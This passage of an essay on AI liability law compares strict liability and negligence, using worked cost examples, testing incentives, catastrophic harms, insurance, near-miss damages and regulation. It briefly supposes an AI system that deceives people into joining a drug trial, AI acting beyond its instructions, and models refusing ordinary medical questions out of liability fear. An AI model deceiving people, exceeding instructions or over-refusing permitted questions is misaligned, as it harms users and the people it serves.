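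- It saves a liable developer $8,000, so the developer comes out $6,000 ahead.

These numbers support making the developer liable, but they don't show that liability should be strict. A developer that leaves out a safeguard that costs $2,000 and is worth $8,000 is probably careless, so the threat of a negligence suit should also persuade it to buy the safeguard. Strict liability would also make the developer pay for the 20% of the risk that remains, and give it a reason to adopt safeguards that no outsider knows enough to ask for.

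Erdil accepts that this approach favours big companies, which can spread the cost of a rare disaster over more customers. A small developer could buy insurance, but arranging it would cost proportionately more.

### Benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models do, even though they can't charge for all the good. Suppose the use in the example is checking free software for security flaws, which is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to other people who rely on the software. The total benefit is $18,000, more than the expected harm of $10,000. But if the developer adds $10,000 to the price to cover its liability, the buyer will refuse to pay it.

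The safeguard doesn't fix this under strict liability. The developer would have to charge $4,000 to cover the safeguard's $2,000 cost and the $2,000 of expected harm that remains, and that is still more than the buyer will pay. Under negligence, a developer that had bought the safeguard would owe nothing for the remaining risk, so it could charge $2,000 and the use would go ahead.

Strangers would then bear the remaining risk without compensation, which is hard to justify to anyone who is hurt. A negligence rule can also allow uses that aren't worth their risks. If outsiders gained only $500, the total benefit would be $3,500, less than the $4,000 combined cost of the safeguard and the remaining harm, but the buyer would still go ahead because they would pay only $2,000. The better rule therefore depends partly on how much outsiders gain from AI, which would be very hard to measure.

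Vaccines, for example, protect people who never buy them, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market. An AI developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine might make its model refuse questions far too often. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer would have to pay because its model made sending email much more efficient, which helped a criminal send malware to more people.

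Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on. Weil adds that governments can subsidise the kinds of AI development that help outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that even a generously subsidised developer would have a reason to block any answer that might get it sued. To prevent this, a subsidy would have to reward individual abilities or answers, and it is hard to imagine a government doing that well.

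Strict liability could instead apply only to exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would exempt email and most medical advice. Ramakrishnan thinks the line would be hard to draw, because attacking a power grid without help, finding flaws in complicated code and finding flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much risk they create. Defenders also need some of the same abilities. The Future of Life Institute relies more on the size of the harm, which is easier to measure, but a developer can't know in advance whether an accident will cause enough harm to cross the threshold.

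Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries infer negligence from the behaviour itself when an AI does something it was not instructed to do. He thinks courts can get most of the benefits of strict liability from this rule.

### Testing and disclosure

Any kind of liability can discourage a company from looking for dangers. If a developer's tests show that its model can help with cyberattacks, the developer can fix the problem, but a future plaintiff may also use the results to help prove that the model contributed to an attack and that the developer knew it could, which might justify punitive damages. Makers of household products have similar fears about their risk assessments. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI because regulators often push makers of other dangerous products to test them, but AI developers have no comparable regulator.

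Under strict liability, a developer has less to fear from evidence that it was careless, because it has to pay either way. Such evidence could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would give developers more reason to avoid evidence that their models cause harm at all.

His example is a developer deciding whether to release a model openly. If a hacker uses a downloaded copy, the victims may never find out which model it was, whereas a developer that runs the model itself can keep logs. The riskier release is therefore harder to trace, which gives the developer a reason to prefer it under either rule. Under negligence, however, a jury could hold the choice to release openly against the developer. The institute's five-year rule for open models wouldn't fully solve the tracing problem, because victims would still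 have to identify the model.

This is a reason for the law to require testing and record-keeping under any liability rule. It doesn't show that developers should be exempt from liability, because a company that expected no lawsuits would also have less reason to find and fix dangers.

### Harms that no developer could pay for

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use AI to deploy a worse virus. A developer with $500 billion in assets could pay only about 3% of $16 trillion. Even a developer that large would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed, and there might be no richer company to hold liable.

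Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability in such cases. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes. Since it can't lose more than it has, its expected loss under strict liability is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion.

| Programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost | Expected harm |
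|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everyone else. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, so if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on it and save $10 million compared with the basic one.

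But if only the comprehensive programme would satisfy a jury, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, whereas with the basic programme it could expect to lose $60 million in total. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. On his numbers, that is true only of the advanced programme, unless the developer also cares about its reputation or the victims.

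One response is to require insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, as Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. An insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge less for safer models. This could work well for the $10 million harm in the earlier example. Insuring against a catastrophe would be much harder, because insurers would have to estimate an unfamiliar risk and no policy could cover the largest losses.

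Weil's more unusual proposal is to award punitive damages for near misses. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that some harms are "practically non-compensable" because nobody could sue or collect the money afterwards. Human extinction is the extreme case. He would therefore make developers pay for creating such a risk when a smaller accident reveals it. If an AI system running a drug trial tricked people into taking part and some of them suffered serious side effects, the developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similarly deceptive system might have done something far worse.

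Using awards for near misses to cover the expected harm from catastrophes works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, an average award of $1 billion per near miss would be enough. If there were only ten, the average would have to be $100 billion, which few developers could pay. Courts would also have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been, and the two sides' experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred.

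Legislators could instead cap liability, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for nuclear power plants. A cap makes insurance easier to arrange and can be combined with faster payment to victims. But Weil objects that it would remove the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Developers' liability is already capped in practice, since they can't pay more than they own, and a lower legal cap would weaken that incentive further. A post on Oxford Law Blogs proposes that AI companies share any liability that one of them can't pay, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

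The remaining option is to regulate models before their release. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would give injury law a supporting role, and would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic proposed a federal bill in October 2026 that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model. The bill would apply when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake.

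Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write good safety rules and prefers to make developers use their own expertise. But he says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve powerful models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.
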